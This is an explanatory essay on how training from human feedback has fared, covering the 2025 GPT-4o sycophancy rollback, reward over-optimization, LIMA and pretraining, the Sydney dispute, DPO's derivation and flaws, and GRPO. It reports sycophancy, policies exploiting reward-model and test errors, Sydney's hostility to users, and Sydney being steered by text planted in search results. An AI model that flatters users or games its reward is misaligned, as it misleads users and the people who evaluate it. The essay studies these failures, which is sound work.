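The best-known case of training for human approval going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI began rolling it out on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had recognized the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

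OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also judged that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

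The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and it went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy evaluations, and committed to treating behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

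This was one company's account of its own mistake, written within days, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of the other changes. Still, the trial couldn't have independently checked the new reward signal, because both measured whether users liked the answers.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

The 2018 plan assumed that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. The experiments on over-optimization suggest that no fixed level of accuracy is enough, because the level needed depends on how hard the policy is trained. A reward model that reliably picks the better of two ordinary answers may be a poor target for a long training run, because the run pushes the policy toward the answers the reward model most overrates.

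The usual reply is that the reward model doesn't have to be right everywhere if developers limit the training and keep collecting new labels. Both are established practice, and the Atari results support them. Gao and colleagues also estimated how much repeated labelling could help. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula gains the term b × d × ln k. In the illustration, at the distance where a single round reaches its peak, four rounds would raise the score from 1.36 to 3.24. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and they expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

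Limiting training also limits improvement. If Aouad and colleagues are right, each further gain needs many times more comparisons. But their theory assumes that someone picks the comparisons in advance, so labels aimed at the policy's latest mistakes might do better. Modest gains may be enough for an assistant that already writes well after pretraining, but the limit matters much more for a system meant to go far beyond what people can demonstrate.

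New labels also help only if the judge notices the problem. The Atari contractors compared clips throughout training, but in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong their feedback was clearly less effective than a program's. They tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and the agent got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour. More labels of the same kind would have reinforced the mistake. The GPT-4o update was sycophantic despite plenty of fresh feedback from users.

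Gao and colleagues warned that their curves may stop holding once policies are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which the policies they studied were not. Long before that point, the defence against exploitation depends on what a judge can see in the time available. A person watching Hero can see that the agent has turned away from the spider, but someone with three minutes to judge a 5,000-token passage may not notice that a statistic in the argument is invented.

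## How much of the success belongs to pretraining

Every language model that RLHF improved between 2019 and 2022 had already learned to write from a very large collection of text. Pretraining and human comparisons can therefore both claim credit for the result. People who give most of it to pretraining make three claims, and they often use evidence for one to support another:

1. Pretraining supplies the model's abilities, such as arithmetic or French.
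2. Pretraining supplies the concepts, such as politeness or relevance, that let a reward model learn what people want from few labels.
3. Pretraining supplies most of the behaviour of an assistant, and a little further training brings it out.

Someone could accept that pretraining supplies the abilities and still think that only RLHF makes them safe to sell.

### Where the abilities come from

When Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017, he hoped to have RLHF working on a language model by the middle of 2018. By the end of 2018, he wanted a first version of amplification, in which models help people with parts of a task too big for them. He later judged both timelines too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

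The LSTM prototype of mid-2017 was not promising enough to scale up. An LSTM processes text one piece at a time and must keep everything it needs from earlier pieces in a fixed-size memory. Transformers, the type of network used in GPT-2 and its successors, were not yet available.

Two years later, the team at OpenAI got good results on simple tasks with GPT-2 and 5,000 human choices. The method of learning from choices had changed little, which suggests that the prototype had lacked a good enough language model. The evidence is weak because Christiano gives no measurements from the prototype, and the 2019 team was larger and had built a lot of infrastructure for language models. LSTM language models also learn by predicting text, so the comparison is between weaker and stronger pretraining, and the type of network changed too.

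Christiano saw something similar with the methods he hoped would follow RLHF, such as debate and splitting up tasks. They worked poorly on GPT-3 but seemed to start working on later models. He had expected them to become interesting with Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and thought he had been off by about two orders of magnitude.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured more directly what each stage of training contributes. They measured how much information someone has to add to a model for it to reach a given score on a test. The addition could be a prompt, training examples or changes to the network's weights, and they counted its compressed length in bits. They applied this to open models with random weights, after pretraining, and after post-training, which means all the training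 that follows pretraining.

The best scores they reached with any addition were:

| Model | Stage | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Following precise instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3, 7 billion parameters | Random weights | 1.1% | 26.6% |
| Olmo3, 7 billion parameters | Pretrained | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | Pretrained | 58.4% | 49.6% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | Post-trained | 82.8% | 70.5% |

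Pretraining accounts for almost all of Olmo3's score in maths. Random weights score 26.6% on instructions, presumably because some instructions are easy to satisfy by accident. The biggest change after post-training was in how much added information a model needed to get a good score. The pretrained Olmo3 reached its best result in maths with about 5 million added bits (625 kilobytes), and its best result on instructions with about 3 megabytes. For post-trained models, adding more than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference.

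These results mostly support the claim about abilities, but post-training also raised SmolLM3's best maths score by 24 points, so it did more than make an existing ability easier to reach. Part of the effect may come from the choice of tests, because both models' post-training data included the training examples for GSM8K and IFEval. The lengths are upper limits, since an undiscovered shorter addition might work as well. The results cover post-training as a whole, so they can't show how much human comparisons contributed.

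### Whether concepts from pretraining save labels

In their 2018 plan, Leike and colleagues conjectured that broadly capable agents would need less feedback, because it would only have to point to concepts the agents already had. They also gave a reason for doubt. An agent that generalises differently from a person may solve a task in surprising ways, so more labels alone would not be enough.

Label counts from the earlier experiments don't show how much pretraining contributed, because the tasks were so different. Training on one Atari game took 5,500 comparisons without pretraining, while training on one style of writing took 5,000 choices with pretraining.

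A better test keeps the labels the same and changes the model that learns from them. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, did this with 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. They trained each on the same small set of human preferences and tested it on RewardBench, where the reward model has to pick the better answer in each of about 3,000 pairs. The best alternative of similar size improved on Meta's Llama 3 models, the usual starting point at the time, by 3% to 14%.

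All 40 models had been through some post-training, so those differences don't belong to pretraining alone. A smaller comparison separates the stages. It covers one family of 8-billion-parameter models, starting with a version of Llama 3.1 that had only been through pretraining. The others are successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model built on it. Each row gives the percentage of pairs that a reward model got right when it started from that version, and guessing would score 50%:

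| Starting point of the reward model | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| After further training on comparisons | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| After further training on checkable rewards | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |

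The results on ordinary chat fit the conjecture well, since pretraining and a small set of preferences were enough to reach 94%. On hard chat, the pretrained model did little better than guessing after training on the same preferences, and supervised fine-tuning added 17 points. So a reward model can also gain something it needs from imitating examples, perhaps a better grasp of the task or just practice with questions and answers. The training stages after supervised fine-tuning made the models slightly worse starting points. Ahrabian and colleagues had few models with published intermediate versions, and warned that larger sets of preferences might change the results.

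If pretraining supplies enough concepts, a model might predict people's judgements without any new labels. Christiano recalls that his group discussed this possibility while developing RLHF. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, reported something close to it. They asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of answers, using the same instructions they gave human judges. On a shared set of 50 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the crowd workers 78% of the time and with the researchers 79% of the time. The crowd workers agreed with one another 82% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 78% of the time. However, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 with RLHF on earlier human labels, so its judgement didn't come from pretraining alone.

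Relying on concepts from pretraining has a drawback, because the pretrained model's preferences come with them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* describes a test in which the researchers asked a reward model, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and collected its score for every token in its vocabulary. A reward model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama by the same developer, with the same preference data, scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models and 27 positive questions, those built on Llama tended to rank words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma words about relationships. The pattern reversed on 27 negative questions, such as what the worst thing ever is, which fits the same difference in values.

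The researchers then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models with identical settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then held steady. Across runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000. Reward models trained from Alibaba's Qwen family did not close the gap with either of the others, even with 100,000 comparisons. The whole dataset behind the 2020 summaries contained about 65,000.

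One-word answers are a narrow test, and the training runs covered only two kinds of value. Still, the results suggest that a few labels can be enough because pretraining helps the reward model judge the many cases the labels don't cover.

### How little it takes to make an assistant

Zhou and colleagues proposed the best-known version of the claim about behaviour, the superficial alignment hypothesis. They hypothesised that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

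"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" (2023) describes fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA, a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts and answers totaling about 750,000 tokens. Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites supplied 400 of them, the how-to site wikiHow 200, and a Reddit forum for short fiction 150. The researchers wrote another 200 and took 50 from an existing dataset of language tasks. They used no comparisons, no reward model and no reinforcement learning.

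Crowd workers then compared the answers of the resulting model, LIMA, with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer better than or as good as the rival's in:

- 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF;
- 58% against Google's Bard;
- 46% against Anthropic's Claude;
- 43% against GPT-4.

LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In a separate check of 50 of LIMA's answers, the researchers rated half excellent and found that all but six met their prompts' requirements.

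These figures slightly overstate LIMA's performance because they count ties in its favour. Workers clearly preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The systems also started from different pretrained models, so the comparison doesn't isolate RLHF. LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 could mean that RLHF adds little or that LLaMA was a better starting point. The researchers who wrote the training prompts and those who wrote the test prompts had been in significant contact beforehand, which gave them some shared assumptions. InstructGPT provides a cleaner test of what RLHF adds, because it was compared with a supervised model of the same size built on the same GPT-3. People preferred the RLHF model 73% of the time.

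LIMA used no reward model, but human judgements of quality still shaped it through the choice of examples it learned to imitate. The researchers took only the top answer to a Stack Exchange question, and only if its score from users' votes was at least 10. In a test with a smaller LLaMA model, filtering examples for quality and style raised the average rating ChatGPT gave the model's answers by half a point on a six-point scale. More varied prompts also helped, but adding examples without more variety had much less effect.

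Leike and colleagues had expected reward modeling to beat imitation in the longer term, partly because people's actions reveal little of the thinking behind them. They weren't sure whether imitation would need more or less data than reward modeling. After pretraining, imitation needed about a thousand examples to handle everyday questions, and many of those were free on the web. Their other objection, that an imitator can't do much better than the people it copies, matters less for everyday questions than for work at the limits of human ability.

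URIAL, a method Lin and colleagues published in 2024, prompts a pretrained model with an explanation of the task and a few examples, without changing its weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested URIAL and simpler prompts alongside fine-tuning. Without any addition, their pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. Adding only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. The shortest additions were mostly prompts, but prompts gave modest gains, and fine-tuning on selected examples did better when more information could be added. On tests of following precise instructions, the models needed additions of a little over a megabyte to reach their best scores.

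A good prompt therefore brings out much, but not all, of what a pretrained model can do. Similarly, human judges preferred InstructGPT's outputs 71% of the time over those of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged it to follow instructions.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to separate the superficial part of alignment from the rest by changing only a pretrained model's last layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token. This produced much of the effect of alignment, but the model still fell short of the fully aligned one, especially on maths problems and on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy.

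The gap may partly reflect the method. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that training only the last layer gave neither short additions nor high scores, and they saw no reason to limit the word "superficial" to that kind of change. Even so, the largest model they tested stalled at about 78% in maths whatever they added, which they took as a sign that the remaining improvement might need considerably more information.

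LIMA's weakest results were on prompts it should have refused, and its training data included just 13 examples of these. It answered 24 of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. The sample is small, and a few hundred more examples might have helped. But a company releasing a public chatbot has reason to care more about those four failures than about a small difference in how much people like its ordinary answers.

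### The dispute over ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and analysts at UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. When Christiano defended his work on RLHF early in 2023, he wrote that the method was not yet very important commercially, because imitation worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that this confused him, because he saw RLHF as approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and so credited it with most of ChatGPT's success.

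Christiano thought other differences mattered much more to ChatGPT's success than RLHF did. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with the public, while earlier versions were mainly for developers, and had made it easy to try. The public hadn't noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, so ChatGPT came as a surprise. He believed that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He cited head-to-head comparisons of two earlier OpenAI models, which suggested that text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, was a real but modest improvement on similar tasks over text-davinci-002, which had supervised tuning.

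Habryka saw this as the likely crux. He thought good dialogues for supervised training would have been much harder to produce than comparisons and would have given OpenAI less control, for example over whether the model made controversial statements, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that OpenAI had almost certainly written example dialogues anyway and that examples give finer control than comparisons, although supervised fine-tuning alone works worse. He thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker.

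Habryka's claim that RLHF was nearly the only difference is too strong. OpenAI's models had improved in other ways since GPT-3, and InstructGPT had already combined RLHF with supervised fine-tuning. But Christiano's examples mostly concern the quality of a model's ordinary answers. Another participant guessed that supervised training and RLHF differ modestly in producing good answers and more in avoiding bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely based on the bad ones. If so, Habryka and Christiano are both partly right. LIMA's results on malicious prompts fit this guess, but they can't establish it without an RLHF version of the same model to compare it with.

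Habryka soon offered the example of Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released for its search engine Bing in early 2023, which was hostile to some users. He relied on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had used supervised training on chat transcripts instead of RLHF, and concluded that the next best method had produced something that couldn't succeed as a product. Gwern added that tests on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to how a chatbot will behave when people try to abuse it. Users had also tried to steer Sydney by planting text for it to find through search, which those tests didn't cover.

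The example is weak evidence for RLHF because nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Another participant, who accepted the guess that Sydney had no RLHF, thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA of early 2022 did not, and neither had RLHF. Habryka conceded that poor data was a plausible explanation. He still offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix the problem with more supervised training and no RLHF, the failures would remain substantially worse than ChatGPT's.

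### An experiment that would separate the views

In InstructGPT's test the RLHF version had more human work behind it, and LIMA's test compared different pretrained models. A better experiment would give the same budget of human time to each of these versions of one pretrained model:

1. A version with only a carefully written prompt.
2. A version with supervised fine-tuning, with the whole budget spent on writing and checking good dialogues.
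3. A version with RLHF, with the budget divided between dialogues and comparisons.

People would have to write the dialogues, because if a model trained with RLHF wrote them, the supervised version would pick up some of RLHF's effects by imitation.

Users would then get one version at random, without knowing which, through the same chat window. The researchers would measure which answers people preferred, how often each version gave a seriously bad answer to people trying to provoke one, and how many users came back. Repeating the test with an older and a newer pretrained model would show how much a better base adds. Giving some users a developers' interface instead of the chat window would test Christiano's point about how OpenAI released ChatGPT.

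On Christiano's view, the supervised and RLHF versions would keep nearly the same number of users, and the base model and the chat window would matter more than the training method. On Habryka's, the supervised version would fail badly under provocation, often enough for a company to withdraw it, even if people liked its ordinary answers just as much. If the supervised version failed less and less as its budget grew, RLHF's advantage would mainly be lower cost.

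## Comparisons without a separate reward model: direct preference optimization

RLHF fits a reward model to people's comparisons and then trains the policy against it, which requires running several large networks while the policy generates new answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a policy can learn directly from the comparisons. The paper's method, DPO, uses no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

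### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under RLHF, in which ρ is the starting model, r the reward, β the strength of the KL penalty, and Z(x) the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

RLHF uses a known reward to find the policy. Rafailov and colleagues solved the same equation for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

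r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Any policy therefore has a reward function, called its implicit reward, for which it is the best policy. Apart from the last term, this reward depends only on how much more or less likely the policy makes an answer than the starting model did.

The last term is a problem, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and nobody can compute it. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Answers A and B respond to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

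r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log( π(A|x) / ρ(A|x) ) − β log( π(B|x) / ρ(B|x) )

Call this difference g. Dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley–Terry formula by exp(r(x, A)) gives the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

If the person preferred A, the loss for that comparison is −log P(A over B), as it is for a reward model. DPO adjusts the policy's weights to lower the average loss. Computing the loss for each comparison requires only the probabilities of the two existing answers under the policy and under a frozen copy of the starting model.

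In the two-answer example used for the KL penalty, the rewards were 0 for A and 2 for B, and with β = 1 the best policy raised B's probability from 0.1 to 0.451 and lowered A's from 0.9 to 0.549. The formula without Z(x) gives log(0.451 / 0.1) = 1.51 for B and log(0.549 / 0.9) = −0.49 for A. Both are below the actual rewards by 0.49, which is log Z(x), so the difference between them is still 2.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, a policy can represent any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt. So in principle, dropping the separate reward model doesn't limit which preferences training can capture.

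### A worked example

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 0.5 over the starting model and lowered that of the other answer by 0.2. With β = 1, g is 0.5 − (−0.2) = 0.7, so the implied probability that a person chooses the preferred answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.7)) = 0.668, and the loss is 0.403. With β = 0.1, g is 0.07, the implied probability is 0.517, and the loss is 0.659. Before training, the policy and the starting model are the same, so every comparison has an implied probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693.

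With β = 0.1, the two changes in log-probability would have to differ by 7 to imply a preference probability of 0.668. The preferred answer would have to become about 1,100 times as likely relative to the other one, compared with twice as likely when β = 1. A small β ties the policy less tightly to the reference model, so the same human choice moves the policy much further.

Each training step pushes the log-probability of the preferred answer up and that of the other answer down, although the combined effect can lower both. The size of the push is proportional to β times (1 − P), where P is the implied probability of the person's choice. With β = 1, this is 0.332 in the example, and it shrinks as the policy's implied preferences approach the person's. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

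### What DPO keeps and what it gives up

DPO still learns from human comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model and keeps the policy close to the starting model. It drops the separate reward model, which had other uses besides training the policy.

A separate reward model can score answers that nobody has judged. The implicit reward learned through direct preference optimization can do this too, but often less well. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that the implicit reward fitted the training data about as well as a separate reward model but generalised worse, especially when the test data differed from the training data.

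Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced much of this gap to wording. They trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, then tested them on paraphrases. The separate reward models were right every time, and the implicit ones only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Making one wording more likely can make another with the same meaning less likely, which lowers the second wording's implicit reward. When the subject changed, for example from general chat to maths or code, the implicit models did as well as the separate ones or better.

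Researchers can also inspect a separate reward model independently of the policy, which was one reason the 2018 plan included one. With DPO, the goal and the behaviour are in the same network and change together.

DPO also gives up automatic feedback on fresh samples. InstructGPT's reward model scored answers to prompts that nobody had labelled. Plain DPO can't use such prompts and learns only from answers already in the dataset, which a different model may have written.

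DPO ties the policy to the starting model more loosely than it appears to. RLHF applies the KL penalty to answers that the policy writes during training, while DPO considers only the answers in the comparisons. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with three possible answers. The starting model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never gives C. In the only comparison, A is preferred to B. DPO's loss is as low as it can be whenever B's probability is zero, so a policy that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time fits as well as one that always gives A. RLHF's optimal policy never gives C, because it scales each answer's starting probability, and C's is zero.

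Real language models give few answers a probability of exactly zero, but Xu and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem in a small simulation. DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23, even though the comparisons didn't cover it. A learned reward model also overrated such answers, but the KL penalty on fresh samples limited the effect.

### When both answers become less likely

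The DPO loss depends on the gap between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. If the log-probabilities in the worked example had fallen by 1.0 for the preferred answer and 1.7 for the rejected one, g would still be 0.7 and the loss would be the same. The preferred answer would be 37% as likely as before, and the lost probability would have to go to answers that nobody had compared.

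Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, but they showed that it can move to answers with the opposite meaning. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", words including "No" and "Never" became more likely.

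Their explanation is geometric. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers, and training on this pair pushes the model's internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never". The subtraction cancels most of what the two words have in common, and the remaining direction can point towards a word with a different meaning. The preferred answer tends to lose more probability when the model represents the two answers more similarly.

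DPO can weaken a model's safety training. Razin and colleagues used it to train a Llama chat model to refuse unsafe requests, but the model's refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the comparisons between the most similar answers prevented the fall, and worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a training step makes an answer more likely if its true win rate is higher than the policy implies, and less likely if it is lower. A good answer can therefore lose probability when the policy already implies too high a win rate for it.

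The problem also appears on test data, where *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both answers fell. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on the effect and proposes a new family of losses to prevent it. Changing the loss may help with displacement, but it doesn't give the policy feedback on its own new answers.

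### The repairs that bring the reward model back

Online variants of DPO supply that feedback. In iterative DPO, developers:

1. fit a separate reward model to the human comparisons;
2. have the current policy write several answers to each prompt;
3. use the reward model to pick the best and worst answers;
4. train the policy on those pairs with the DPO loss, then return to step 2 with new prompts.

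*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO, which generates and scores new answers at every training step. Unlike PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, it doesn't need a value head, an extra output that predicts how much reward to expect. But it does need a reward model, which DPO was designed to avoid.

Two-stage methods, which train a reward model and then optimize a policy against it, usually do better than DPO in practice, but it isn't obvious why. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) pointed out that passing comparisons through a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling from the policy adds none. They proved that RLHF and DPO reach the same solution if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

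Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attributed much of the gap to the reward model. They trained DPO and iterative DPO on the same comparisons, starting from the same 2.8-billion-parameter model, and scored the results with another reward model. The separate reward model was better than the implicit one at finding the best and worst of 2 to 16 new answers. It computes its score with one small final layer, while the implicit reward depends on the probability of every token. When labels were randomly flipped, the implicit model memorised them and the separate one could not. The implicit model's extra flexibility may therefore make it easier to learn chance patterns in the data.

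Zhang and colleagues then used the separate reward model only to estimate the probability that people would prefer each answer in the existing pairs, and trained the policy on those probabilities and the original labels. This closed about half the gap without generating any new answers.

### Head-to-head tests

The results depend heavily on who ran the test and how well they tuned the rival method:

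| Test | DPO | Method with a separate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues: Reddit summaries preferred to human-written ones | 61% | 57% (PPO) |
| Rafailov and colleagues: the same policies on news articles | 36% | 26% (PPO) |
| Xu and colleagues: wins in direct comparisons of dialogue, with 28% ties | 30% | 42% (PPO) |
| Xu and colleagues: answers rated safe | 95.8% | 99.5% (PPO) |
| Zhang and colleagues: average win rate against two sets of answers | 63.3% | 72.7% (iterative DPO) |
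| Xu and colleagues: programming contest problems solved | 0.0% | 22.4% (PPO) |

GPT-4 judged the summaries and the dialogue, while other trained models judged safety and determined the win rates that Zhang and colleagues reported. In a separate check by Rafailov and colleagues, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues used models with at most 6 billion parameters. For dialogue, they found no prompt or sampling setting with which an existing PPO model beat a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters.

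Xu and colleagues argued that PPO had done poorly in academic tests because researchers ran it badly. On the programming contests, their untuned PPO solved 7.7% of problems by one measure, while the supervised model it started from solved 12.0%. Larger batches and two other changes raised PPO's score to 21.4%. So DPO's early wins partly reflect how easy it is to use, which matters to a small team but is little evidence of how well either method can perform at its best.

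The contest result is the most dramatic in the table but the least relevant to human comparisons, because PPO's reward came from running each program on test cases rather than from a reward model trained on people's judgments. Still, the programming tests show that better labels don't fix every weakness of DPO. On another set of problems, iterative DPO used nearly perfect labels from test cases, yet the largest model's score on the easiest problems fell from 38.6% to 34.2%. PPO raised it to 44.4%.

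A separate reward model can also increase the harm done by bad labels. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, iterative DPO still beat plain DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%. When they flipped 45%, iterative DPO scored only 11.3% and plain DPO scored 37.6%, because the iterative policy trained on the mistaken choices of a poor reward model. With no labels flipped, iterative DPO took 2.67 hours to train, compared with 0.92 for plain DPO.

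### What open-weight developers have used

Developers who release their models' weights have combined these methods. The Allen Institute for AI used DPO in Tülu 3 in 2024 and again in Olmo 3 in 2025, both times after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, with online reinforcement learning. But most of that training used answers that a program could check, so R1 is weak evidence for reward models learned from people.

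Swamy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers of the most capable models almost always fitted a reward model and then used online reinforcement learning. DPO remains attractive where generating new experience is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes an agent for long research tasks whose developers used DPO to avoid the cost of online training. They had a supervised model attempt each task several times, paired the two best attempts with the two worst, and trained on about 21,000 pairs. Such examples show that developers use DPO, but not how often.

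### Whether DPO refutes the bet

DPO can be read as refuting the bet because the 2018 plan centred on a separate reward model. Learning a policy directly from comparisons was already an alternative before 2018. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, trace that approach to work by Akrour's group in 2011 and Wilson's in 2012. Christiano and colleagues chose to learn a reward first, and DPO shows that a useful chatbot doesn't need that step.

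Someone who thinks the 2017 bet was on comparisons can see DPO as confirming it. People still choose between two outputs, the Bradley–Terry formula still turns the choices into a training signal, and the policy still has an implicit reward function. DPO also requires fewer resources, which let more developers train on human preferences.

The results of the online variants indicate that a separate reward model isn't necessary for learning from comparisons but often improves it. Swamy and colleagues suggest that this is because judging answers is simpler than producing them, so a model can learn to judge from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning can then search for answers that the model scores highly. This explanation is close to Assumption 2 of the 2018 plan and would support the plan.

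Razin and colleagues tested one version of this explanation on the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point in a network once. An implicit reward model distinguished correct trips from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, even though the implicit model's policy couldn't produce a single correct trip. The need to produce answers therefore doesn't explain why implicit rewards are less accurate at judging them. It could still explain why a policy trained without fresh feedback produces worse answers, which is a narrower form of the explanation Swamy and colleagues gave.

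Win rates also don't measure whether people can examine the goal apart from the behaviour. DPO could match RLHF on every test in the table and still give people no way to examine the goal separately. This matters little for a chatbot whose answers people can read, but more for a system whose work they can't judge directly. DPO's derivation also doesn't carry over unchanged to such systems. Khorasani and colleagues note that the theory behind DPO covers single choices and environments without chance, whereas an agent's actions can have uncertain results. Their algorithm learns from comparisons without a reward model even when results are uncertain, and it beat reward-modeling methods in a simulated grid world. The preferences were partly synthetic and followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so it is unclear whether the method would do as well with real people.

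## Checkable rewards and written rubrics in place of learned human preferences

Direct preference optimization removes the separate reward model but still needs comparisons. For tasks with a right answer, developers can do without both. A program compares the model's final number with the known solution, or runs its code on test cases, and the result is the reward. Papers usually call this kind of checkable reward a "verifiable reward". The policy can't exploit a learned reward model's mistakes, because there isn't one, but it can still exploit mistakes in the test.

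### One training step with four answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek developed a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and describes it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on its reasoning model R1. One step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program tests each answer and gives it a reward.
3. The algorithm works out how far each reward lies above or below the group's average. This is the answer's advantage.
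4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

The formula for the advantage is

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If the policy writes four answers to a maths problem and one is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If two of the four were correct, the advantages would be 1 and −1, so a correct answer is reinforced more strongly when it is rare. Rewards of 10 and 0 would give the same advantages as 1 and 0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

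If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the question. A policy that solves a problem one time in twenty has a 19% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts, and a 56% chance in sixteen, the number DeepSeek used. The method therefore depends on a pretrained model that already gets some answers right. DeepSeek's researchers similarly noted that their model's pretraining text included a lot of maths and code, so it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

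Each answer gets a single advantage, which applies to all of its steps. When a correct answer contains a faulty step, that step is reinforced too.

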